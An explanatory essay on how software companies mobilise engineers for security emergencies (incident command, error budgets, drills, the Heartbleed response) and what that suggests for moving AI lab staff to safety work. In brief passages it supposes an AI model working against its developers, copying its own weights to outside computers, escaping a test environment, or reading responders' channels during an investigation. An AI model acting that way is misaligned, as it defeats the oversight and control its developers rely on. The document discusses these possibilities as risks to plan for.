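# All-hands security responses in software companies, and what they show about moving AI lab staff to safety work

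## What is an all-hands security response, and what might it tell an AI company?

In an all-hands security response, a software company temporarily moves many of its engineers from their ordinary work to an urgent security problem. Companies do this when someone finds a serious flaw in software they run or sell, or when an intruder has broken into their systems. The move can begin within hours, and some engineers may stay away from their usual projects for months.

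Several people inside and outside AI companies have proposed that, in a crisis, a developer should shift staff and computers from making its models more capable to keeping them safe. AI companies have little experience of such shifts, but software companies have been making emergency shifts of their own for more than twenty years, so their responses are a natural precedent to study.

### Flaws, fixes and the people who make them

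A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or run commands on someone else's machine. An exploit is a program or method for using the flaw. A vulnerability may exist in a product for years without causing harm, but the danger increases once an exploit circulates, because an attacker then needs little skill.

A patch is a change to the software that corrects the flaw. Engineers can write one in an afternoon, but installing it on every affected machine takes far longer because they have to find each copy of the faulty code and check that the patch breaks nothing else. In the meantime they look for a mitigation, which blocks the attack temporarily, perhaps by switching off the feature that contains the flaw. Removing the flaw itself is called remediation.

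Companies often need so many people because they have to find the copies of the vulnerable code. Log4j is a free component that programmers build into other programs to record what those programs do, and thousands of software packages contained it when a vulnerability in it became public in December 2021. In February 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry specialists, to review major cybersecurity events, and Log4j was its first case. The board found in its *CSRB Review* that many companies could not quickly identify where the vulnerable code was in their systems. The engineers who built each service know best what is inside it, so a central security team cannot find the code alone and the company has to interrupt those engineers.

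Those engineers normally belong to product teams, each of which builds and maintains one part of what the company sells. Their managers plan weeks or months ahead, mostly around new features. Security engineers usually form a separate, much smaller group. They review designs, test for flaws, watch for intruders and ask product teams to fix what they find. Those fixes compete with new features for the product engineers' time.

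Large services also have an on-call engineer, who is alerted when a system fails. Engineers take turns on call, so a few people can always start work at any hour. If the problem is too big for them, the company may declare an incident, meaning an event that needs an urgent and coordinated response. One person, the incident commander, then directs the response and assigns tasks, whatever that person's usual rank. A company can also impose a feature freeze, which halts work on new product features but allows exceptions such as security fixes. This frees the engineers who would have built those features.

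### Emergency responses and security pushes

People use "all hands" for two rather different undertakings, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

An emergency response covers the first hours to weeks after an alarm, when engineers contain and fix a specific threat. It is fairly clear when the work is done, because the intruder is out or every affected machine has the patch. People join because their own system is at risk and return to normal work when it no longer is, so the number of responders rises and falls without much planning.

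A security push is a planned effort of weeks to months in which many engineers leave product work to strengthen security in general. They might review old code, close unused accounts or tighten the rules on who can reach which system. Because there is always more of this work to do, the company has to choose an end date or set exit criteria, the conditions a team must meet before returning to its normal work. Feature freezes fall mostly into this category. An emergency response can also lead to a push, for example when a company deals with a break-in and then decides that its defences need months of repair.

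Emergency responses and pushes are both surges, meaning temporary moves of many staff to urgent work, but they require different abilities. A company needs alerting tools and clear authority to get two hundred engineers into a call within an hour. To keep them off their own projects for a quarter, it needs an executive who is willing to keep disappointing customers. An AI company might need either kind of surge. It would need an emergency response if thieves copied a model or a model broke out of its test environment. Making the next generation of models trustworthy is much more like a push, because the work takes months or years and has no agreed end point.

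### Capabilities work and safety work

In an AI company, capabilities work makes models more capable, and safety work keeps them secure, monitored and behaving as intended. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which presents an economic model of a leading AI developer, defines the two similarly. It counts training stronger models and looking for better methods as capability research, and anything that lowers the chance of the models doing harm as safety research. It also accounts for serving customers, which uses the same chips as both kinds of research.

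The model's reference case assumes that 50 per cent of computing power goes to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. These figures were chosen for calculation and do not measure any real company, but they illustrate a complication that ordinary software firms hardly face. A programmer who moves from features to patches needs little new equipment, but a researcher who moves from capabilities to safety may need many chips for experiments, and those chips must be taken from other uses. In the model, where they should come from depends on the share of computing power that customers will receive once the company has finished building stronger models. If that share is above a certain threshold, the company loses less by taking the extra computing power from customers than from research. Below the threshold, some should come from research too.

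Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists the Claude developer's safety goals and target dates, divides technical safety work into three areas. Security prevents theft, sabotage or manipulation of the models. Safeguards prevent dangerous use of them. Alignment ensures that the models do not cause harm on their own and that they behave consistently with the constitution, Anthropic's description of how they should behave. An ordinary software engineer would find most of the security work familiar, but perhaps little of the alignment research, so it matters a great deal which area a surge of staff is meant to serve.

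In his January 2025 essay *What's the short timeline plan?*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn counts security among the bare minimum measures for a company whose AI can already replace a top researcher. If outsiders can steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the model can copy itself to outside computers, most other alignment efforts become ineffective, because nobody can guarantee that whoever runs the copy will apply them.

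### Who has proposed moving people across

In March 2022 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory DeepMind, described one version on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022). He said that as AI came close to matching general human abilities, it might be best to pause "the pushing of the performance of these systems" and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving their limits mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists to join in, had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao, and compared the gathering to "Avengers assembled". He gave no timetable. The people he named were outsiders, so his idea is closer to emergency recruitment than to reassigning a company's own engineers.

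Readers of the transcript raised two objections that also apply to most later proposals. One asked why, if there is so much important work to do, anyone should wait for the systems to feel strange before starting it. Another doubted that DeepMind's safety committee could stop anything once Google, its owner, had a lot of money at stake.

In July 2026, Hassabis called for a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and for a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers if major risks came to light, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Fortune, 2026). A slowdown may free up capabilities researchers, but someone still has to decide what they work on next.

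In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, researchers at a fictional company find signs that its leading model is working against them. In one of the two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company quickly vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, "quintupling total expertise". If that means five times as many people, the company had only about ten alignment researchers before. The vote, the recruitment and the training of a safer model all happen within roughly a month of story time. *AI 2027* states plainly that this ending is not a recommendation.

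In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, recommended slowing the development of superintelligence so that it would arrive around 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That plan needs wide agreement. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a separate roadmap for a world without that agreement, drafted by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the plan. The roadmap assumes a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company improves its models until they can automate both AI research and technical safety work, then pauses and uses most of its lead for safety.

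The pause comes so late because more capable models can do more of the safety work. The roadmap acknowledges that methods for controlling the models might fail before that point, which would give the company a reason to stop sooner. More drastically, the company could stop improving its models altogether and let competitors overtake it. It could then "redirect all resources to AI safety" and pass its results to whoever takes the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would accept this. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

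Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that leading AI companies have a looser plan of the same kind. She said that when AI begins to automate AI research, they intend to turn much of that labour towards safety. She meant mainly the labour of AI systems. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents already produce over three days' worth of research for each day its human researchers work.

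Cotra complained that the companies attach no figures to the plan, for either AI or human labour. She guessed that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put only 100 of them on safety because of intense competition. The period in which the switch to safety work could help might last about twelve months. She thought a sudden switch would go badly, since any plan that needs a large corporation to change course abruptly faces "big headwinds". She would rather see companies raise the share of labour spent on safety on a schedule beforehand. Wiblin suggested the switch could also fail if managers debate it until it is too late.

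The software cases can partly test Cotra's remark about large corporations, because software companies say they have changed course abruptly, and some say they did it in hours.

How well a transfer works may also depend on how large the company's safety effort already is. The forum comment *There are many ways to improve employee incentives* argues that a company which already gives dozens of per cent of its staff and resources to safety could gradually absorb the rest into that effort, whereas one with a tiny safety effort probably could not. This seems right to me, since newcomers need someone to explain the work to them. *Ten people on the inside*, a forum essay, considers a company where about ten employees work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) with a minimal budget. Its plan relies on people outside the company to do research that the ten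 can use.

Some writers expect the pressure for a shift to safety work to come from employees. In the comments on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one reader wants concerned staff to stay in their jobs so that many of them can one day press their bosses to pause or to shift resources to alignment. Another wants a strike now for the same purpose, and someone replies that strikers today would lose their jobs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a middle course, in which individual researchers pledge to stop their work if certain conditions hold.

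Other proposals are for governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a state-led project keep the flexibility to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests that it cannot continue safely. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends a reserve corps of technical experts who already have security clearances and whom the US government could call up in a crisis. Clearing them in advance matters because vetting is slow, though a company that moves its own staff can skip most of it.

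### Four things to read off each case

Most of these proposals are vague about how quickly staff would move, how many would move and for how long. A manager would have to settle those questions first, and four facts about each software case help answer them.

- The time from alarm to reassignment. The clock starts when the company learns of the threat, which may be days before the public does, and stops when engineers actually put down other work. An executive's announcement can come well before that, or after it.
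- The number or share of staff who moved. A hundred engineers are a fifth of one company and a rounding error in another. Part-time help also needs separating from full-time work.
- The planned length and the actual length. A large gap suggests that nobody had settled what would count as finished. Outsiders can rarely see both, although Anthropic logs changes to its own target dates, including one from May 2026, when it put resources into security hardening and postponed another project.
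- What the company left undone, and what lasted. Late features and neglected maintenance belong here, and so do new teams, tools or rules that outlived the surge.

The share of staff will be the hardest of the four to establish in an AI company. Cotra would like developers to report how they divide human labour, running AI models and fine-tuning them between safety and capabilities. She also notes that somebody has to decide what counts as safety research, and that checking the answer would take auditors with deep technical knowledge. It is also far easier for a manager under pressure to relabel an existing project as safety work than to staff a new one.

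### How good the evidence is

Most of what is known about these surges comes from blog posts by engineers and open letters by executives at the companies that ran them, who have customers to reassure. A company that responded slowly, or gave up its freeze after two weeks, has little reason to publish anything. The published cases therefore probably make surges look faster and more successful than they usually are, though nobody knows by how much.

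The review of Log4j is an exception, since the Cyber Safety Review Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Even so, half of the board's members came from private-sector security, and its deputy chair was a Google vice president. The board's summary of its findings covers vulnerable code, disclosure and the limited resources of volunteer programmers, but does not include a count of the engineers whom companies reassigned.

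Companies often write of "hundreds of engineers" or "the whole company" without saying how many people took part, whether they worked on the problem full time, or how many stayed into the second week. Dates are usually more reliable, because outsiders can check when a patch came out or a product launch slipped. Admissions of delay and failure also deserve more weight than claims of success, since a company gains little by inventing problems.

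## How does a software company put hundreds of engineers on one emergency within hours?

A software company can respond quickly mostly because it prepares before the emergency. It has already decided who answers alerts at night, who gives the orders and which work can wait. It probably borrowed this method from American firefighters.

### From wildfires to web services

The Incident Command System (ICS) gives fire crews from different towns standard roles and a shared vocabulary, so that when they meet at a large fire they know at once who is in charge and who does what. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running large services, dates the system to 1968. Duffy, in a blog post on its history, traces its principles to the California fires of 1970. Hospitals, utilities and the Red Cross have since adopted versions of it.

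The Incident Command System (ICS) reached software companies through site reliability engineering, a practice Google developed for running large services. Brent Chapman, a former air search-and-rescue pilot and incident commander, persuaded Google's senior managers to standardise how the company handled incidents. He then adapted ICS to create Incident Management at Google, according to the biography accompanying his *Incident Command for IT*. The *Managing Incidents* chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* sets out the basic procedure.

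That procedure developed around outages, when a service fails by accident. Google also uses it for attacks and for extreme-risk vulnerabilities, even if nobody is yet exploiting them, according to the crisis management chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*. Heartbleed is one of the chapter's examples of an extreme-risk vulnerability. Patching many interdependent systems in a hurry takes the same kind of coordination as responding to an outage.

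### The alarm and the declaration

Monitoring software watches a service, for instance by counting failed requests, and alerts the on-call engineer when a figure crosses a set limit. At GitLab, a code-hosting company, the engineer on shift may reverse any recent change to a feature's on-off switch without asking permission, according to the handbook page *Incident Roles*. If that doesn't help, the engineer has to decide when to call other people. Someone absorbed in a technical puzzle can easily leave this too late, so Robinson, Noonan and colleagues, in *Disaster Planning*, recommend a fixed limit on how long a first responder may struggle alone, and suggest starting with 15 minutes.

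The engineer also assigns a severity level, which determines how large a response the problem gets. PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, publishes the procedures its own staff follow. Its *Severity Levels* has five levels, shortened here.

| Level | Typical problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Many customers affected by a critical failure, or a vulnerability that exposes customer data | Page an incident commander, tell executives and the public |
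| SEV-2 | Many customers cannot use the product properly | Page an incident commander |
| SEV-3 | Partial failure, or one that could soon become SEV-2 | Urgent page to the team that owns the service |
| SEV-4 | Minor fault that customers do not notice | Non-urgent page to that team |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | A ticket for that team to deal with later |

Severity scales differ between companies, but Atlassian, which makes software for managing work, also gives a security breach its top level. PagerDuty tells staff who are unsure between two levels to assume the worse one and save any debate for after the incident.

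Robinson and Noonan recommend rating an incident's severity, which measures the damage, separately from its priority, which sets how quickly people must respond. Responders deal with a priority 0 incident before any other work. Once a critical fix is in place, the priority may drop to 1 or 2 while engineers clean up, but the severity usually stays the same. If one team treats a problem as priority 0 and another, knowing less about it, treats it as priority 2, the second team will be slow to send help. Some companies also have a signal, such as Cloudflare's priority codes, for emergencies that displace much of the product plan.

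Next someone declares an incident. Google advises doing so if any one of these conditions holds:

- fixing the problem requires a second team;
- customers can see the outage;
- an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it.

A flaw such as Log4Shell, the Log4j vulnerability, meets the first condition immediately. The person who declares the incident says so plainly and names the commander. Google also advises warning executives that teams may bypass normal processes until they have contained the threat. Other work can then stop without anyone asking for an exception.

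Published timelines suggest that companies lose more time deciding to declare an emergency than gathering people. At 7:53 on the evening of 6 October 2017, a PagerDuty engineer received an alert that the company's time servers were drifting. Over the next hour and a half, two other teams noticed errors in their own services, and everyone used a chat channel to try to fix them. The on-call engineer declared a major incident at 9:49, nearly two hours after the alert. Within six minutes, the commander had assembled every on-call engineer whose service depended on the time servers.

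A worse case began at Google on 22 May 2017, when a developer noticed that the company's voice assistant was fetching certain files far too often. His team paused the release, misidentified the cause, raised a usage limit and resumed the release. Over the weekend of 3 June it reached every Google Home speaker, and half of users' requests failed. The team never declared an incident. On Sunday, thirteen days after the developer first noticed the problem, a manager raised the limit again and the failures stopped.

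These timelines affect how to measure a response. For most of the time between alarm and reassignment, a few people may be hoping that the problem is small, and better alerting tools won't shorten that period much.

### Who may summon whom

According to PagerDuty's *What is an Incident?*, any employee can trigger an incident response at any time by paging a commander in the company chat. At Google, the person who declares an incident becomes its commander by default and holds every role they haven't delegated.

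The commander then needs people from other teams. Each team has already put someone on call, listed by service on a company roster. PagerDuty's *Different Roles* explains that in large incidents an internal liaison pages these engineers on the commander's instruction. The engineers have to join the call when asked, and the commander does not have to negotiate with their managers, who in effect agreed when they drew up the roster. The roster may be the most important arrangement and the hardest to improvise, since a company without one would have to find a willing expert in each team while the damage was going on.

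An outage in Google's Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs customers' programs on groups of machines called clusters, shows how a response adds people as it goes on. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters. The London on-call engineer received the alert at 6:41 one morning, Pacific time, and declared an incident at 7:06, with four people involved. By 9:10 the chat channel had a dozen participants, including on-call networking and computing engineers. The new communications lead then sent an "all hands on deck" email to lists the team had prepared beforehand, and a member of the service's security team answered it. She noticed that the component that issues machines' credentials was not starting. The responders traced this to a corrupted file and ended the outage at 12:11.

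Over the whole response, 41 people appeared in the chat, including on-call engineers from six teams. That is the only headcount in the workbook's four cases, and it is well short of hundreds. The same steps could bring in more people, but none of the published cases shows them used at that scale.

Paging everyone is a poor substitute for an on-call roster. PagerDuty used to page its whole engineering department and found that most of the people who joined had nothing to do. Some of them were not on call, and after a 3 a.m. page the whole department could get little done the next day. It now pages only the engineers on call for the affected services.

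A commander has the authority to wake people, but not to keep a team off its product plan for a month. Robinson and colleagues recommend naming a "champion" in advance to handle such conflicts, someone senior enough to commit staff and work out competing priorities with other leaders.

### Why the commander outranks the chief executive

PagerDuty's *Incident Commander* makes the commander the highest-ranking person on the call, and even an intern can qualify for the role. Commanders don't need deep technical knowledge because they don't fix anything themselves, but trainees must know roughly how the company's services fit together and have taken part in at least two major incidents. They also spend a week shadowing a working commander, then a week leading while that person watches.

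Rank is a poor guide to who should be in charge during an incident because senior people arrive late, know less than those already working and are hard to contradict. If a vice president suggests a different fix, half the engineers may switch to it while the rest continue with the original. Even a request for a list of affected customers takes somebody away from the repair. PagerDuty trains incident commanders to ask an executive who overrides them, "Do you wish to take command?" An executive who says yes takes over all the commander's duties, and one who says no must stop interrupting or leave the call. This applies to the chief executive too.

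Commanders also learn to give each task to a named person with a time limit, because people on a call tend to leave a general request for help to someone else. Before acting on a plan, they ask if anyone has strong objections, which brings out serious doubts faster than asking whether everyone agrees. PagerDuty tells them that making a wrong decision is better than making none.

The person in command can change during an incident. In the Kubernetes outage, the London engineer handed command to a colleague in Seattle, who had more experience with the procedure, before the usual changeover. *Scaling the Incident Response*, a chapter published by O'Reilly, also allows a more senior person to take over for business reasons.

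Companies differ on how far the commander's authority extends. PagerDuty calls the commander's decisions final, but Google says that executives usually make the gravest choices, such as shutting down a critical system, with the commander advising them. An AI company would need to know in advance which rule applied to a decision like withdrawing a model that millions of people use, because executives would join that call.

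### Dividing the work and keeping it going

As more people arrive, the commander hands out roles. An operations lead directs the technical repair, and under Google's rules only that person's group may change the affected system. In the book's invented example of why this matters, a well-meaning engineer makes a change without telling the others, and the last working servers restart and fail. A communications lead updates staff, executives and customers so that they don't have to interrupt the engineers. A planning lead handles less urgent work, such as arranging the next shift, ordering dinner and recording each temporary change so that someone can reverse it.

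During a break-in, the commander may also appoint a remediation lead. This person lists each damaged system and plans its repair while investigators are still tracing the intruder, so planning doesn't have to wait for the investigation to end. In a small incident, one person can fill several of these roles.

The responders keep a shared running log, usually a document that several people can edit at once, with the current status at the top. New arrivals read it instead of asking the operations lead what is going on. The chat channel is a second record, which ran to 26,000 words in the Kubernetes outage.

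Tired people make mistakes, so Google recommends that no shift, including the commander's, last more than 12 hours. PagerDuty rotated its commander and engineers every four hours through the night of the time-server incident. Before a handover, the outgoing team updates its written records and each lead briefs a successor. The outgoing commander explains what they would do over the next 12 hours if they were staying, and the new one accepts command aloud. A company with offices on several continents can hand the work to an office further west as each workday ends, while a smaller one may have to accept a slower response so that people can sleep.

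The commander should also send people away. Once the cause is clear, PagerDuty has the commander name those who must stay and release everyone else. Robinson and colleagues advise setting exit criteria during recovery, for example that the service works fully again or that engineers have removed every threat the risk analysis identified. If nobody announces the end, people assume the emergency is still going on.

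Finally, someone writes a postmortem, a review that describes what happened and lists repairs, each with a named owner. Google's practice is not to assign blame, presumably because engineers who fear punishment would withhold useful details. The Kubernetes postmortem listed 28 action items. Product teams have to fit such items around feature work, so an emergency that lasted one morning can take up engineers' time for much longer.

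### The arithmetic of sixty people

If sixty engineers work on one problem and any of them might need to talk to any other, there are 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 possible pairs. Putting them all on one call wouldn't work either, because thirty people on a call quickly lose focus, according to O'Reilly's chapter. The chapter also says that under stress, one person can manage five to seven people.

Take seven as the limit. Eight leads could manage only 56 engineers, so sixty need nine. Nine leads are too many to report to one commander, so two deputies divide them, five to one and four to the other. (PagerDuty uses "deputy" for a standby commander, but here the word means somebody who manages several leads.) Now count the reporting lines:

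- 60 from the engineers to their leads;
- 9 from the leads to the deputies;
- 2 from the deputies to the commander.

This structure connects 72 people with 71 lines of communication, instead of the 2,556 needed to link every pair. But twelve of the 72, or one in six, only coordinate.

With the same method, a commander with seven deputies, each with seven leads, each with seven engineers, can direct 343 engineers through 399 reporting lines. The engineers alone could form 58,653 pairs. Doubling the number of engineers roughly doubles the reporting lines but quadruples the pairs, which is why an informal arrangement that works for ten people breaks down at sixty.

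In this structure, a question from one engineer to another in a distant group has to pass through six links, up to the commander and back down. The shared log makes most of these relays unnecessary. In practice, responders also build the structure gradually, splitting off a group when a separate problem appears. In PagerDuty's *Complex Incidents*, the leaders of these groups report to the commander in place of the individual experts. Each group works on its own call, has a deadline for reporting back, and disbands when it has finished. The Kubernetes response formed seven task forces, with at most four active at the same time.

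To direct 343 engineers, a company must quickly find 57 people to coordinate them. The coordinators need to know the procedure, but they don't have to be the most senior or expert people. Newcomers to a field take longer to become useful at the technical work than to learn the procedure.

### When an intruder may be watching

In an outage, Google's engineers restore the service before working out what went wrong, but in a break-in they finish the investigation before repairing anything. An intruder who sees passwords change may hide, or may destroy as much as possible before leaving. Google expects responders to start by spending five minutes calming down and planning, and observes that reviews rarely find that starting five minutes sooner would have helped.

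Secrecy makes it harder to call in everybody. An intruder may be reading the company's email, so responders may need new laptops and chat accounts on separate systems. The commander decides who may know what and explains those limits to each helper. A company-wide appeal like the one in the Kubernetes outage could alert the intruder. Google makes an exception to secrecy when the danger is immediate and obvious, as with a widely known flaw that attackers can easily use. Even switching the system off in full view may then be justified.

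The largest and fastest responses will probably mostly follow public vulnerabilities, where there is no secret to keep. The response to a suspected break-in starts with a small group and grows later, to avoid alerting the intruder. An AI company that suspected its own model of working against it would also need to keep its response secret, which could be difficult because the model might have access to the chat channels and code that the responders use.

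### Error budgets, or deciding beforehand when product work stops

Declaring an incident frees the people who work on it from their other work. Reliability engineers use an error budget, an agreed amount of permitted failure, to decide when a whole team should stop releasing new features.

The team first sets a target, such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding. The error budget is the remaining 0.1 per cent, which allows about 40 minutes of complete downtime over 28 days. A stricter target of 99.99 per cent would allow about four minutes. The team can also count failed requests. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) allows 1,000 failures for a service that receives one million requests in four weeks. Small everyday errors also use up the budget. In one worked example, Google Cloud assumes they take half of it, which would leave about 20 of the 40 minutes for a real outage.

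Under Thurgood's policy for an imaginary game, if the service has exceeded its error budget in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until it is back within target. The exceptions are security fixes and fixes for the most urgent faults, rated P0, which the policy defines as "all hands on deck". Thurgood attributes roughly 70 per cent of outages to changes, so the halt removes the most common cause while the team makes repairs.

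The policy requires engineers to work on reliability during the halt if their team's own code or procedures caused the overrun. They may continue working on features if the cause was, for example, a company-wide network failure. Anyone who disagrees with the calculation or its consequences can take the dispute to the chief technology officer, who decides.

Developers want to release features and reliability engineers want the service to stay up, and in the middle of a crisis each side can make a good case. If they agree on a limit beforehand, they only need to check whether the service has passed it. In Google Cloud's version, the response escalates in steps. Automated alerts first warn the reliability engineers, who call in developers if they cannot protect the target by themselves. The reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day error budget has run out and nobody has found the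 cause.

The error budget can also determine when the halt on releases ends. If a service with no other errors goes down completely for 50 minutes, it exceeds its budget by ten minutes. It stays over budget until the outage begins to drop out of the four-week window, so the halt lasts about four weeks. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling window because the response then depends less on the date of the outage. With a budget that reset each calendar month, the same outage would stop releases for weeks if it came on the 2nd and for a day if it came on the 30th.

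Halting releases does not by itself move engineers to the emergency, because developers may keep writing features. Google Cloud has seen unreleased changes pile up this way, followed by a series of broken releases once the halt ended. If the company wants the engineers' time, it has to stop feature development as well as releases.

The error budget has a more serious gap for security, because it counts failures. An intruder who quietly copies a database causes none, so the service can be well within its target while the company loses its customers' records. The policy allows security fixes during a halt, but security weaknesses can't trigger one. Somebody senior still has to judge that the weaknesses are bad enough to stop product work.

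An AI company that wanted a rule for automatically moving staff to safety work would first need a metric to trigger it. One option is the rate at which its models take unauthorised actions, measured by monitoring that the capabilities teams do not control. The rate would only be as accurate as the monitoring, and a company could meet its target by monitoring less closely.

### Drills

Skill at running incidents fades quickly without use, according to Google, and a well-run service provides little practice, so companies rehearse. The simplest exercise is a tabletop discussion in which a facilitator describes an attack and participants explain, or preferably carry out, each step of their response. Robinson and colleagues expect 10 to 20 decisions in an hour, with lawyers, press officers and senior managers taking part alongside engineers. At PagerDuty, staff deliberately break parts of their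 own systems every week on "Failure Friday", and a trainee usually commands the response. Staff there also play a computer game in which several people must defuse a bomb together before time runs out.

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing, known as DiRT, is much larger. Organisers stage a controlled emergency that does not affect customers, and teams respond as if it were real. The 2019 exercise simulated a major earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area. It tested, among other things, who could respond on site if employees had families and homes to look after, and how engineers elsewhere would take over if local teams could not hand over control. In another exercise, engineers used emergency credentials to get into the company's networks while the security team checked that the right alarm went off. Google also cuts the power to entire data-centre buildings to see if users notice.

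In some drills, a red team (employees who attack the company's own systems for practice) warns senior leaders but usually not the people who will have to respond. Other drills exclude a key manager or expert, because teams often rely on one person's memory when they think they are following a procedure. An AI company could run a similar drill for moving researchers to safety work. A day-long drill would probably show who lacks the access or knowledge to start.

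### Does any of this shorten incidents?

The evidence that these procedures speed up recovery is weak. Google says in one chapter that planning and practising its procedure reduced its average time to recovery, and in a workbook chapter that managed incidents end sooner. Neither chapter gives a figure for the improvement, the number of incidents or a comparison group. Google is describing its own method in both, and PagerDuty has a commercial interest because it sells incident-response software.

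The workbook's cases do not fill the gap, because Google chose them for teaching and ordered its own three from badly managed to well managed. The voice-assistant fault went on for thirteen days without a commander, but it was obscure and did little harm at first, and a formal response might have missed the cause too. The first commander of the Kubernetes outage set up no formal structure, but her successor did about two hours after the first alert. Google concluded in its review that the responders could have ended the outage by 10 a.m., about two hours sooner than they did, if they had been able to return everything to an older working version, so that delay was mostly due to a missing tool.

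In 2018, Google had early notice of two flaws in Linux, the operating system underneath most of its services, that would let attackers overwhelm its servers with little traffic. It put a team of incident managers on the problem full time, and Robinson and colleagues credit planning for the good outcome. But Google's engineers could also patch running machines without restarting them, and they quickly got a vice president's permission to do so during a halt on code changes because they had already tested the method. This case is also hard to interpret, because the account doesn't show how much the incident managers helped.

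The chapters describe what Google tested in its drills but do not compare response times before and after. Robinson and colleagues advise companies to time each stage of a response, in drills and in real incidents, and a company that did so could check whether drills made it faster. PagerDuty's 2017 timings show that the commander assembled the team in six minutes, while the repair took more than eight hours.

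## How did companies respond to Heartbleed in 2014?

Heartbleed created an emergency for thousands of companies on the same day in April 2014. It was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a free code library that many of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. Anyone could test from outside whether a site still had the flaw, and researchers did this for weeks. The evidence on how quickly companies fixed it therefore does not depend on what those companies chose to publish.

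### A reply that was too long

Either side of an encrypted connection between a browser and a website can send a "heartbeat", a short message that the other side returns to show it is still there. The sender also states the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check against the actual length. An attacker could send a single byte, state a length of 65,535, and get back that byte followed by the next 65,534 bytes in the server's memory.

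Those bytes might include a stranger's password or part of a private key, the secret number a website uses to prove its identity. Attackers could not choose which piece of memory they got, but they could ask again as often as they liked. OpenSSL did not log heartbeats, so few victims could tell afterwards that they had been attacked.

A German graduate student, one of OpenSSL's unpaid volunteers, made the mistake that caused Heartbleed in 2011, and a British consultant approved his code. According to *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014), thousands of large companies used the code and none of them reviewed it. The faulty version came out in March 2012, so attackers had two years to find the flaw before defenders did.

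The correction was tiny. OpenSSL now discards any heartbeat whose stated length is greater than its real length. But a company with vulnerable servers had much more to do:

- patch OpenSSL on every server;
- restart the programs that used it, since a running program keeps the old code in memory;
- create a new private key and obtain a new certificate, the document in which a certificate authority (a company that browsers trust) confirms that a key belongs to a site;
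- ask the authority to revoke the old certificate, because a thief with the old key could otherwise impersonate the site until the certificate expired;
- tell users to change their passwords.

Companies had to patch and restart their servers before replacing keys and passwords, because a new key or password on an unpatched server could leak just like the old one. Patching and restarting stopped the leak, but secrets might already have escaped. Dumitraș (2014), who helped measure the response, points out that this was a separate threat. Companies had to deal with it without knowing whether anyone had stolen anything.

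### Seventeen days of secrecy

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a study published that November, pieced together how the news spread.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google patches its servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, receives a private warning and patches |
| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL's core team |
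| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, finds the flaw independently |
| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's National Cyber Security Centre |
| 4 April | Akamai, which also delivers other companies' websites, receives a private warning and patches |
| 6 April | OpenSSL starts to alert distributors of the Linux operating system |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells OpenSSL, which publishes the patch at 17:49 UTC |

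Google may have found the flaw before 21 March. It would not say when it found it, and its records show only that it had a patch by that date, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. OpenSSL published when it did because a second group's discovery of the flaw alarmed its team, since criminals might have found it too.

Facebook also knew in advance, but Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Cisco and Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, did not. Google told OpenSSL that it had warned some infrastructure providers in confidence, but refused to name them publicly. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called this "quite unethical". Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought it was perfectly reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first, and said that groups that receive advance warnings always leak. Jussi Eronen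 of the Finnish centre would have kept the secret for longer so that more sites could patch before publication, though he accepted that each extra person told made a leak more likely.

The companies that knew early could work quietly and choose when to act, but they did not finish everything before the news broke. Durumeric and colleagues had records of encrypted connections from seven research and university networks. These show that Google's servers dropped the heartbeat feature between at least 12 days before the bug was made public and 15 April, and Akamai's between at least four days before and 18 April. Both companies may have patched long before they switched the feature off everywhere, so these dates set an outer limit on how long the work took.

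Everyone else in Europe started on Monday evening. A contributor to a mailing list archived by Openwall (2014) noted that most of the security team at Debian, a Linux distributor, was in western Europe, where the rush to respond came in the evening and night.

### What the companies said about their own responses

Cloudflare published the most detailed account. It heard about the problem without learning the bug's name, and its engineers rebuilt OpenSSL without the heartbeat feature. On 7 April, Sullivan told customers in *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities* that they were "automatically protected". The fix prevented further leaks, but Cloudflare had not yet investigated whether attackers had already taken customers' private keys.

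According to Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath*, the company's engineers then attacked their own test server and found no trace of a key in the memory it returned. Still unsure, they put a vulnerable server on the internet on Friday 11 April and invited the public to steal its key. Someone did so in nine hours. The engineers' test had misled them because their server handled little traffic, and a busy server leaves more remnants of its key in memory. Cloudflare concluded that a determined attacker would need about two hours.

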